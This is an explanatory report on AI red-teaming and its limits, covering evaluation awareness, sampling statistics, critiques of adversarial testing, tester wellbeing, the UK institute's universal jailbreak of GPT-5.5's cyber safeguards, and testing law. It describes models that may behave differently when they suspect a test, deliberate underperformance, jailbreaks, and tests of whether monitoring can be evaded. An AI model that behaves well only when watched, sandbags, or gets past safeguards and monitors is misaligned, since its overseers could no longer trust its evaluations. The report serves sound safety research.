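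*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, separates recognising a test from behaving differently because of it. It also examines whether models recognise the test itself or only react to its format. A report that a model "showed awareness" could mean any of these.

The problem also affects tests of ability, where a model might deliberately do badly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that a high score could lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI's playbook reports that the model still answered correctly and showed little sign of holding back. But Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test in 52% of these samples, compared with none in the versions without the threat. The good behaviour is still evidence, but much of it comes from samples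 in which the model may have known it was being tested.

Testers can correct for a judge's errors by having people label a sample of answers. They have no similar sample of how a model behaves when it classifies a conversation as definitely not a test. Records of real use come closest, but they are available only after release, and few outsiders can see them.

### When testers find nothing

Suppose testers draw 300 conversations at random from a chatbot's ordinary use and find no harmful outputs. If the true rate were 1%, they would still see a clean sample about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, they can therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. For a chatbot with a million conversations a month, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 harmful outputs a month. Dividing three by the number of clean conversations gives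 the approximate upper limit, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean conversations.

A judge that misses harmful answers raises this limit. If it catches only half of them, the true rate could still be about 2% even when it flags none of 300 conversations.

Red-teamers seldom sample at random. They choose attacks they expect to work, so their success rate can be far above the rate in ordinary use. The testers of the health-advice chatbot succeeded in 60% of their slow conversations. If only one real conversation in 10,000 follows that pattern, the chatbot will produce about six harmful outputs this way per 100,000 conversations. The rate in ordinary use could also be higher than the testers' rate, for instance if customers often phrase a question in a way no tester tried. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* includes a formula for a mixture of harmful and innocent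 prompts, but to use it a developer has to know what share of prompts is harmful, and that share may change once attackers learn that an attack works.

For the same reason, 300 failed attacks do not show that fewer than 1% of all attacks would succeed. Nobody can draw a random sample from all the attacks that people might invent. CSET concludes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none, and that its results are a snapshot under particular conditions.

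A failed search can be informative if there is reason to think the testers would have found a weakness had there been one. CSET suggests also attacking a version without safeguards. If the testers easily get harmful outputs from that version and none from the protected one, the safeguards probably stopped those attacks. If they fail on both, the model may lack the ability or the testers may lack the skill, so the result is almost no evidence about the safeguards. Skilled testers, long conversations and a large budget make a failed search more convincing, but only for the version tested. A developer that later retrains the model, changes a filter or gives the chatbot a new tool has to test it again.

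## Objections to treating the tester as an adversary

The threat model for the health-advice chatbot included both worried users who might act on bad advice and users who would push against a refusal. Many red-teaming exercises cover only the second kind. Critics say this focus leads testers to overlook unintended harm and can harm the people who play the attackers. They also say it has reduced red-teaming from questioning an organisation's plans to prompting a model. Some security specialists have the opposite complaint, that AI red-teamers don't think enough like attackers.

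### Harm without an attacker

One researcher described to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues a model's English and Chinese answers when asked whether using a mobile phone for a long time would affect the user's eyesight. The English answer warned that it would inevitably ruin the user's vision, and added sarcastically that going blind now would save trouble later. The Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Anybody might ask this question, and the model answered it badly without being tricked.

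AI testers pay less attention to harms that involve no attacker, such as a model that reinforces racial stereotypes or treats speakers of some dialects worse than others. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace this neglect to red-teaming's military and security history. Red teams defended against enemies, so they came to think of harm as something that hostile people do. AI testers inherited this idea and usually picture a threat as someone trying to game or break the system.

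A tester looking for a successful attack could miss unequal treatment of dialects. Suppose the health-advice chatbot receives 1,000 messages about a lingering cough in Standard American English and the same 1,000 messages in African-American English. It recommends a doctor's appointment in 800 of the first set and 700 of the second. Either answer could be reasonable for any single message, so no answer breaks a rule and the attack success rate is zero, even though 100 people would miss out on the recommendation because of how they write.

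Other harms come from the organisation that deploys the system. Gillespie and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which Air Canada was liable for a false claim by its customer-service chatbot. If the company with the health-advice chatbot closed a telephone line staffed by nurses, older customers who struggle to type would lose that help, even if every answer from the chatbot were correct. No prompt would reveal this harm, because it comes from closing the line.

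Gillespie and colleagues also compare AI red-teaming with the early days of social media content moderation. Many companies first relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge what was harmful, and often underestimated the harms that women, racial and ethnic minorities, and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities faced. Gillespie and colleagues fear that AI companies will repeat the mistake, since these companies rarely discuss how they decide what counts as harmful. This argument from analogy concerns who is on the team as much as the role they play, because engineers could have the same blind spots whether they pretend to be ordinary users or attackers.

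Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose team at Microsoft does imitate ordinary users, give the objection some direct support. They think that most AI safety research assumes adversarial intent and overlooks failures that happen "by accident". But adversarial testing also finds accidental failures. At DEF CON in 2023, the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Gillespie and colleagues themselves describe red-teamers who play harmless users, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice.

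Alvarado Garcia and colleagues would go further and stop treating red-teaming as a search for as many failures as possible. They suggest building scenarios around particular groups, such as teenagers who use chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and defining the risks with experts and the people affected. They also want testers to assess a conversation as it happens, to catch the point at which a harmless exchange turns harmful. They haven't tested whether this finds more serious problems than an open search. A scenario designed around teenagers' ordinary habits would also reveal little about what a determined criminal could do with the same chatbot.

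### More realistic attackers and clearer rules

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, a position paper from Scale AI, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) agree that red-teaming research has chosen many of the wrong problems, but they propose a quite different remedy. They want researchers to prioritise testing products against clear safety rules over "abstract social biases or ethical principles". The right rules depend on the product, as with the answer about cannabis that suited the health service but not the homework app. Where a developer has published no rules, researchers should work out plausible ones from its stated goals or common industry practice.

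Wang and colleagues also want the imagined attacker to have the same opportunities and limits as a real one. An attacker who uses a company's chatbot can't send endless suspicious requests, because the company may ban the account or fix the weakness. Someone who downloads an open-weight model faces no such limit and can also retrain it. A little retraining is generally enough to break the safeguards, so a study that allows this attacker only prompts leaves out an easier method. Real attackers can also spread an attack over several messages, and Wang and colleagues say that models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to this.

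Realistic tests of a voice assistant include accents, background noise, interruptions and people who switch between languages. Testers who only convert written attacks into synthetic speech will miss much of this.

The roadmap distinguishes a model from a product, which is an application built on a model, and from a system, which also includes monitoring, company staff, users and the surroundings. The surroundings can determine whether an action is harmful. An agent saving a password in a web browser may be safe on a personal computer but dangerous on a public one, so testers who record only the click can't tell whether it was harmful.

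Companies also have more ways to prevent harm at the level of the system, where they can monitor whole conversations, ban people who keep making harmful requests, and quickly block a newly discovered jailbreak. Wang and colleagues want red teams to test the monitoring too, by trying to complete a harmful task without anyone noticing. Monitoring after the fact suits harms that build up over many requests, such as a spam campaign, but it is not enough where a single answer could cause a catastrophe.

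The two camps agree on more than the roadmap's dismissal of "abstract social biases" suggests. Both want testers to hold longer conversations and pay more attention to where people use a product. Wang and colleagues even recommend testing a workplace assistant with some testers acting as ordinary office workers and others as intruders.

They still disagree about who should define harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may benefit from a chatbot that is fun and addictive, even if it is unhealthy for some vulnerable users. If the company's rules allow this, a tester who follows them has nothing to report. The roadmap partly addresses this by asking testers to look for harms the rules miss. It also concedes that tests based on a company's policy may not capture risks to society as a whole, and that researchers who want to study those risks must adopt their own definition of harm.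 Alvarado Garcia and colleagues would involve the people affected from the start.

Bias can also be a concrete product failure, as when a model that a company uses to screen job applicants tends to match speakers of one dialect with lower-prestige jobs. Testing against clear rules will catch this only if somebody has written a rule about it.

Leal (2025), in *Security methods, safety goals*, argues for thinking more like an attacker. Leal runs automated attacks on AI systems and describes testing 24 models set up as business chatbots with identical safeguards. The attacks worked on every model, with success rates from a few percent to well over 60%, and Leal says any creative user could have written them. Leal doesn't name the models or explain how the answers were judged, so the figures mainly suggest that such weaknesses are common. Leal warns that a company that ignores the attacker's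 mindset can have impressive safety documents and still have a chatbot that fails against the first moderately competent jailbreak.

Leal also recognises the opposite danger, that a company which treats testing purely as a security matter tends to measure breaches and neglect biased treatment, deceptive persuasion and subtler effects on users. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Leal, it narrowed the institute's focus to threats such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and dropped bias and other social harms. Critics of the adversarial approach fear this kind of narrowing, although the government's priorities may explain it better than testers' habits of thought. Leal proposes keeping the attacks but judging the work by how much harm it prevents, such as fraud or leaked data, instead of by the number of weaknesses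 found.

Testers do need to imagine an adversary when they look for deliberate misuse. An attacker can search for one unusual input that works and reuse it, while a sample of ordinary conversations would probably never include it. To find unequal treatment or a bad deployment decision, testers need to compare groups, study real use and talk with the people affected. The first objection is therefore mainly to the dominance of adversarial testing. It applies to the method itself only when someone uses a low attack success rate as evidence that a product treats people fairly.

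### Questioning the plan as well as the model

In the thirteenth century, the Catholic Church established a "Devil's Advocate" to question the cases of people nominated for sainthood. Gillespie and colleagues mention this as an early form of adversarial testing. The advocate tested a decision, and Majumdar and colleagues want AI red-teaming to do so again. They point to a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers and officials to challenge assumptions and bring opposing views into their planning. They think AI companies miss the point when they only test what they have already built.

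They also object to the idea that a red team's goal is to break things or collect "gotcha" flags. They see red-teaming as a shared effort to find what an organisation did, or failed to do, that could make its system fail in real conditions. Engineers would look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulations, and specialists in the field for effects on real people.

Their alternative has two levels. Micro-level red-teaming tests the model to find the limits of what it can do, unusual cases that reveal unexpected behaviour, and risks that could appear after release. Macro-level red-teaming covers the life of the whole system in seven stages. The table gives examples of what a red team would question at each stage, applied to the invented health-advice chatbot.

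| Stage | What the red team questions | Example for the health-advice chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Whether the problem needs AI, and who could suffer | Would a searchable list of medicines be enough? |
| Design | How people might misuse the system or rely on it too much | Will users notice when the chatbot is unsure about a dose? |
| Data | Whom the data leave out, and whether someone could tamper with them | Do the data cover doses for children? |
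| Development | Outside software and choices made in training | Could a compromised software library change the dose limits? |
| Deployment | Heavy use, failed updates and unexpected behaviour by users | What happens if the safety filter stops working? |
| Maintenance | Gradual decline and warnings that staff ignore | Who notices when a medicine's label changes? |
| Retirement | Leftover data and the move to another service | What happens to old conversations about symptoms? |

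Majumdar and colleagues add a "meta-level" to coordinate the other two. Testers and planners should share their findings with each other. If testers get dangerous advice in long conversations, the company should reconsider whether the chatbot needs to hold long conversations. If planners learn that many customers will be over 80, testers should write prompts with those customers in mind. The meta-level also includes watching for changes in the system's behaviour over time and for slow effects on society, such as changes in people's habits or jobs.

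Interviews by Ren and colleagues support the case for starting red-teaming early. Early decisions, such as fixing the model or setting a narrow purpose, could make a product hard to change even after red-teamers had found clear ethical or functional problems. Red-teamers also often had no direct contact with users, which made it harder to argue on users' behalf. Ren and colleagues recommend involving red-teamers in user research and throughout development.

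The same interviews suggest why this would be difficult. Junior testers struggled to get colleagues to act on a known flaw, so they would have little hope of persuading a director to abandon a product. A macro-level team would need standing similar to that of the US Navy's submarine red team, which answered to a senior official outside the programme it was criticising.

The proposal also makes red-teaming very broad. Companies already have people who deal with data protection, software security, maintenance and legal risk. A red team can usefully question their work, but if every check in the table counts as red-teaming, outsiders learn even less from the name about what a company has done. Majumdar and colleagues describe red-teaming as only one part of a larger set of tools. That description fits poorly with their macro level, which covers almost everything a company does with a product.

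They also complain that cybersecurity turned red-teaming into a purely adversarial exercise, yet they want AI testers to learn much more from cybersecurity. These views are consistent if they mean its procedures for reporting and fixing flaws. But they acknowledge those methods may not transfer well to AI systems, which behave less predictably than ordinary software and depend more on their social setting. They also say the tools for tracking failures across a whole system still need to be developed. They did not test the framework on a real product, so nobody knows how many additional problems it would find or what it would cost.

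Majumdar and colleagues accept prompting a model as one of the two levels in their scheme, but they object when companies do only that. Their historical argument is strongest against a company that says it has red-teamed a product when nobody was free to ask whether to build it.

### How testers see themselves

Both critics and defenders of the adversarial approach tend to assume that testers see themselves as adversaries. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had been trying to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers started with the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. Participants included engineers, academics, an artist and a stock manager at a cannabis farm.

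The testers had no agreed name for their work. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red-teaming, and others preferred terms such as "alchemy" or "spellcasting", partly because they often didn't know why an attack worked. The researchers themselves chose the term "red teaming".

The participants did use the language of attack, most often the metaphor of a fortress with guards to bypass, walls to get around and back doors to find. But most were motivated mainly by curiosity and enjoyment, and tested the systems in their own time. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them said. Another challenged friends and family to get a chatbot to suggest crimes. Many were also worried about the technology and wanted to warn people. One hoped to show that a clever opponent could quickly defeat the companies' controls.

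Inie and colleagues conclude that red-teaming is non-malicious. They were likely to reach this conclusion because they studied people who openly shared their attacks, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to tell them about a crime. Still, the interviews show that people can use an attacker's methods without malicious aims.

Participants who thought of a model as a fortress also noticed harm that involved no attacker. One of them described some ordinary problems to a counselling model he was testing, and it replied that he should probably kill himself. From such accounts, Inie and colleagues distinguished cases by whether the user was trying to get harmful content and by whether the harm fell on the user or on someone else. Participants' examples of unintended harm included false information that people rely on, violent or pornographic material shown to children, and bias against particular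 groups.

The user's intentions can affect how serious a failure is. Someone who spends twenty messages goading a chatbot into an insult is unlikely to be shocked by it. But if the same effort gets the chatbot to reveal private information, the leak is serious whatever the user intended.

The interviews also give the critics some support. Several participants doubted that offensive language was among the most serious harms, and one said that people didn't care whether an AI said racist things. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not men, but only four agreed to an interview. A group that finds its own targets tends to test what interests its members, even if none of them is hostile. However, most of the participants were not professional red-teamers, and companies have since built much larger testing programmes.

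### The strain of playing an abuser

Paid testers may have less freedom than the hobbyists Inie and colleagues describe, who could choose their targets and stop when they liked. Gillespie and colleagues quote a red-teamer who suggested a motto for the job: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." They describe red-teamers who take on the persona of a harasser, sex trafficker or terrorist, invent a plan such a person might follow, and then read what the model produces.

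They warn that this can cause moral injury, which is distress from violating one's own moral code or failing to prevent a violation. Content moderators also see disturbing material, and some have developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). But moderators mostly review what other people have made. Red-teamers help create the material, and those who succeed may feel guilty about being good at the job.

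In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor" and compare it with other occupations. They cite a survey of 188 content moderators in which those who more often saw distressing material reported more distress. They also cite reports of actors who took on their characters' symptoms or thoughts, and studies in which US veterans who had killed someone had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after allowing for how much violence they had seen.

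A red-teamer knows that no real person is getting hurt, so the comparison with veterans is weak. A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is a closer comparison. Participants gave simulated electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. They knew she wasn't real, but they still showed physical signs of stress. The reaction was weaker but still measurable when she communicated only by text. This makes it plausible that abusive conversations with a chatbot could upset a tester, but it doesn't show that the distress lasts or becomes an illness.

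There is very little direct evidence. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), Zhang, Milton and colleagues found that few if any studies in their field had examined red-teaming itself, and noted that non-disclosure agreements often hide the work from researchers. Claims about testers' distress come mainly from *AURA* (2024), for which Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed and interviewed moderators, data labellers and red-teamers between June and August 2023. Pendse and colleagues cite it for reports of poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness and moral injury, and for the finding that people felt worse about themselves as they got better at red-teaming.

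Only nine of the 67 people who completed the survey did any red-teaming, and five of those also moderated content or labelled data. Of the 22 people interviewed, seven did some red-teaming and only one did it exclusively, so it is hard to tell whether red-teaming or their other work caused the distress. Participants came through contacts at technology companies and their suppliers, and through referrals. All but one of the survey's participants worked full-time, so the survey provides little evidence about volunteers or people paid per task.

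The papers are also not fully independent of one another. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is a co-author of *AURA*, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, the essay by Gillespie and colleagues and the paper by Pendse and colleagues. The last two take much of their account of red-teamers' experiences from *AURA*. Citing it again adds no new cases, though this is no reason to doubt those experiences.

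However, Anthropic measured the well-being of the crowdworkers who attacked its models in 2022 and found that they felt positive about the tasks. They could choose their own topics, and Anthropic had consulted specialists about how to protect them. A full-time tester whose employer assigns topics like child abuse or terrorism may have a very different experience.

Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers borrow habits from these other occupations. Actors have routines for leaving a role behind, such as discussing the performance with others. A red team could do the same, use separate accounts for adversarial work, and vary people's assignments. It could also tell testers which safeguards their findings led to, since moderators felt better about their work when they knew it had helped someone. In one study, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used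 mental health services were not significantly less distressed than others. This doesn't show that the services failed, because people in greater distress may be more likely to seek help.

Gillespie and colleagues make a similar point about public contests. Organisers have called an event safe because nobody used the therapists on call, but some people who need help may not ask for it. Employees may worry about what their manager will learn, and contractors may have no health benefits. Confidentiality agreements can also make it harder to talk to friends or colleagues about the work.

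Having testers play ordinary users instead of attackers wouldn't necessarily make their work easier. Playing a suicidal teenager or the target of racist abuse may be as upsetting as playing the abuser. Ren and colleagues recommend more contact with users but recognise that it would add to red-teamers' emotional burden. People from marginalised groups who are invited to test for discrimination can bring knowledge that a company lacks, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that this can become exploitative if the company uses these testers' painful experiences and gives little back.

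This objection concerns the method more directly than the other two. Adding surveys of users or reviews of a company's plans would not help a tester who still spends the day writing as a child abuser. Better working conditions can reduce the strain, and so can automation that writes and judges the worst material. But Pendse and colleagues expect automated attacks to leave people with the cases that models handle badly, which could be stranger and more disturbing than what testers see now. Gillespie and colleagues add that companies may spend less on support once they believe machines do most of the work.

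## How findings reach a decision to release

After a red-teamer reports a finding, someone usually ranks it by urgency, engineers attempt a repair, and testers try the attack again. Managers then decide whether to release, restrict or delay the product, and how much to publish about the finding. People outside the company see few of these steps.

### Triage, repair and retest

Triage, or sorting findings by urgency, begins with checking that they are real. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes reproducing, fixing and retesting reported jailbreaks. Reproducing a jailbreak can take many attempts because a model's answers vary. One that works nine times in ten is usually more urgent than one that worked only once, unless the rare one exposes something catastrophic.

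The company also has to establish whether the whole product failed or only one part of it. When expert red-teamers attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards against biological misuse, the most persistent got the model to answer questions it should have refused, but a separate program that checks for dangerous content caught the serious cases. The GPT-5.5 system card (April 2026) reports that the released version blocked all the serious jailbreaks OpenAI had verified from these tests.

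Engineers can often choose where to fix a weakness. GPT-5.5, for example, is first trained to refuse hacking requests. A fast program then picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which blocks the most dangerous answers. Accounts that are repeatedly flagged get further review and can lose access. Changing a filter is generally quicker than retraining a model, but it leaves the weakness in place for anyone who gets past the filter.

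A repair can also block too much. OpenAI asked a council of cybersecurity advisers where its safeguards might hinder defenders. The advisers wanted many kinds of vulnerability research to remain available if researchers worked on their own software, open-source software or a laboratory system and produced only defensive results. They thought some advanced defensive work was too sensitive for the general public but should be open to verified specialists.

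After engineers repaired the hypothetical health-advice chatbot, the testers repeated their 50 slow conversations and got 4 harmful outputs instead of 30. This retest shows only how well the repair works against those same attacks. If the testers also wrote 50 new slow conversations about other medicines and got 15 harmful outputs, the repair would be much less effective against attacks the engineers hadn't seen, and the company would be wrong to rely on the earlier count of 4 when deciding whether to release the chatbot.

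The company still has to decide what result is good enough. If it had agreed before the exercise to delay the release if more than 2 of 50 slow conversations went wrong, 4 failures would mean a delay. If it picks the limit after seeing the result, with a release date approaching, it may well decide that 4 is acceptable. Feffer and Sinha list questions they want organisers to answer before an exercise begins, including how much risk is acceptable, who will carry out the repair, how anyone will check that it worked, and who is accountable if it didn't.

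### The test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and OpenAI published enough about the test for readers to trace most of the path from a finding to the release decision.

The institute first measured what GPT-5.5 could do. OpenAI provided one version close to the planned release and another that refused fewer hacking requests. One task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, never did. The simulation lacked many defences a real company would have, and the model failed a separate test on an industrial control system. Still, the institute judged that the model might be able to attack a small, poorly defended business network by itself once someone gave it access,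 so its safeguards mattered.

The institute's experts then attacked the safeguards and found the universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long conversations where the model acted as an agent. The experts needed six hours to develop it, but an attacker can reuse it. Spread over 100 requests, six hours comes to less than four minutes each.

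OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. The institute could not verify that the final version of the safeguards worked, because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI's four-sentence account of the test does not describe the updates or give a result for the jailbreak after they were made.

OpenAI had other evidence about the version it released, from separate exercises in which outside red-teamers attacked the same cyber safeguards. That version blocked every serious jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from those exercises. This is better evidence than a test of an early version, but it covers only the attacks those testers found. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received an internal version of the company's safeguards report and concluded that the safeguards reduced the risks enough. OpenAI released the model without the institute's final check.

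There is a case for that decision. The institute's experts had early access and software built to strengthen the attack, and few criminals could match their skill. A real attacker would also risk losing their account. OpenAI had limited some of the most dangerous abilities, such as searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale, to verified users in a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. But OpenAI's own playbook for outside evaluations recommends this kind of test, and the safeguards failed it. Experts could defeat an earlier version in less than a working day, and there is no public result from an outside test showing whether they could still defeat the final one.

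OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, with concrete improvements to OpenAI's systems. It mentions their work on biological misuse and on measuring abilities, but does not say what the improvements were.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more heavily and released it in stages. In the card for the preview, OpenAI reports searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one Nvidia A100 chip. Testing continued during the preview, when a serious finding could still have affected the wider release.

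### Six exercises and what became of them

Feffer and Sinha's 2024 survey compared six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and on Claude 2, and the 2023 contest at DEF CON. All six found problematic or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

The exercises differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had, and what happened to the results. Some organisers ran a single round, while others used early findings to choose later targets. Experts generally had few limits on their time, and two exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers and contestants had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, so they tended to look for failures that were quick to produce. Some early work that organisers called red-teaming was open-ended exploration of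 what a model could do.

Organisers also disclosed very different amounts. Only three of the six exercises produced public examples of harmful outputs, and only one of those three released its full set of attacks. Anthropic kept the details of its national security testing private because it considered them too sensitive, and began testing a process for sharing such findings with the people who needed them. Organisers usually reported what they paid crowdworkers but gave no comparable figures for expert teams, and none published the full cost of an exercise. Developers of publicly available models often did not report how they had fixed the problems. As a result, Feffer and Sinha often could not tell whether a developer had dealt with a risk adequately.

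Some secrecy is sensible, since a working attack can help criminals. But a developer could with little danger publish what the exercise cost, or which serious risks nobody tested. Without knowing the cost, an outside group can't judge whether it could afford to repeat the work.

Feffer and Sinha also classified 104 research papers by the kind of risk covered. Sixty-nine dealt only with risks on which people may disagree, such as hate speech. Nineteen dealt only with risks that Feffer and Sinha consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. Fourteen covered both kinds, and two covered neither. Feffer and Sinha conclude that researchers spend too much effort on outputs that may be acceptable in some contexts. But the totals depend on some debatable choices, such as counting instructions for building a bomb among the risks on which people may disagree, partly because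 similar information is available elsewhere.

Feffer and Sinha see value in red-teaming because every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. But they call broad reliance on it close to "security theater". The public may imagine a thorough inspection with agreed standards, whereas the exercises were often exploratory, the testers influenced which risks got attention, and nobody had to report whether the repairs worked. Feffer and Sinha also analysed organisations' comments to NIST on red-teaming and concluded that public discussion of it does more to reassure regulators than to solve the problem.

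The survey covers only what companies had disclosed, and Feffer and Sinha accept that industry may use red-teaming effectively in private. All six exercises date from before 2024. The GPT-5.5 card is more informative than many of those earlier accounts, since it names several outside testers and reports that one of them broke the safeguards. But like the earlier accounts, it doesn't let outsiders judge how well the repair worked.

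### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model could pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

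Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the EU AI Act does not require approval before a release, and it sets no maximum attack success rate. It allows a company's own staff to do the testing. Providers must keep the records available to regulators but need not publish them.

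The United States has no comparable federal duty. Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government, but it did not make release depend on those results. President Trump revoked the Order on 20 January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but its law does not require red-teaming.

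The federal government returned to testing with an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the order established classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a period for government review before release. Developers can choose to give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days, under confidentiality and nondisclosure rules, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported on the day of the signing, in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, that the order imposes no licensing or advance approval.

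Officials had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework, and said on 3 August that they had finished it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests measure whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. They therefore mainly measure ability and reveal little about a model's safeguards. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The government had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

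Representatives of more than ten companies reviewed the framework at the White House on 4 August. According to 高 (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*), the framework applies only to closed models, so it does not cover developers of open-weight models for now. Jessica Ji of CSET told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

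Two events in June support Ji's view. The Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to take two of its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and officials individually approved some of those partners. The testing framework gives the government no power to stop or restrict a release, but the government can evidently do so by other means.

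Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026) that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. An auditor could check whether a company fixed the problems its red team found, if the contract allows access to the records.

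### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. British regulators already require them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and some AI researchers want developers to write them for advanced models. Red-teamers have to find something wrong before anyone considers a delay, but with a safety case the developer has to show why the release is acceptable, so missing evidence is a reason to wait.

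The argument starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones that people can check. For the health-advice chatbot, the main claim might be that adults in one country can use it without a serious risk of dangerous medical advice. The company could support it with four smaller claims:

- Ordinary users rarely receive dangerous advice. A large random sample of conversations from a limited trial would provide evidence.
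- People who try to get around the safeguards need more skill or time than the threat model gives them. Red-teaming would provide evidence.
- If a new jailbreak spreads, staff will notice and block it within a day. Testers could check this by using a fresh jailbreak without warning the staff who monitor the chatbot.
- The company tested the same version that it will release. Its engineering records should show this.

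Red-team results are mainly evidence for or against the second claim. A successful attack can disprove it, but failing to find one supports it only to the extent that the testers resembled the attackers in the threat model. Red-teamers can also challenge the argument itself, for example by pointing out that the trial included nobody over 80, or that the staff who monitor the chatbot don't work at weekends.

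In a safety case for GPT-5.5, OpenAI could have defended the main claim despite the universal jailbreak by arguing that monitoring, account bans and restricted access would still prevent serious harm. But if the argument had relied on the repaired safeguards to stop an expert, it would have had a gap, because the institute never confirmed the repair. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report which safeguards they tested and how closely the test matches the broader claim. By that standard, the institute's result is evidence about the version it attacked, and a reviewer would have to ask for a new test of the final version.

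A badly written safety case can give false confidence. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company that writes its own safety case after choosing a release date could make the same mistake. The case needs a reviewer who is willing and authorized to reject it.

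### Tests that could have stopped a release

A red-teaming exercise can stop a release only if it produces results in time and someone with the power to delay the release is prepared to act on them. OpenAI's 2025 contest came too late to do this, because the company had already published its two open-weight models.

The institute's test of GPT-5.5 found the jailbreak in time. OpenAI could have delayed the release until the institute had checked the repair, but the institute had no power to make it wait. The test informed OpenAI's decision and led to changes in the safeguards, although it was not a condition of release.

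According to Feffer and Sinha, an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because doing so would conflict with its interests. An external team may be more willing to, but it often has no power to enforce that recommendation. They suggest combining the two, with some way of making the company disclose what the testers recommended and how it responded.

Even an internal warning may have no effect. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was hacked. According to emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which was then done without appropriate security checks.

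None of the six exercises stopped a release, but this does not prove that red-teaming never does. Feffer and Sinha found their cases by searching for public reports, and a company that abandons a model after a bad result has little reason to publish one. A delay of a few weeks may look like an ordinary change of schedule. Six cases chosen this way are too few to estimate how often findings lead to a delay or cancellation.

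Outsiders can seldom tell whether an exercise could have stopped a release. They would need to know when the company received the finding, what result it had agreed to treat as unacceptable, and who could order a delay. OpenAI did not say in its account of the GPT-5.5 test what result it would have treated as unacceptable. The government's interventions in June 2026 are almost as hard to interpret. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models, and questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic.

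## What invited outside testers may see and publish

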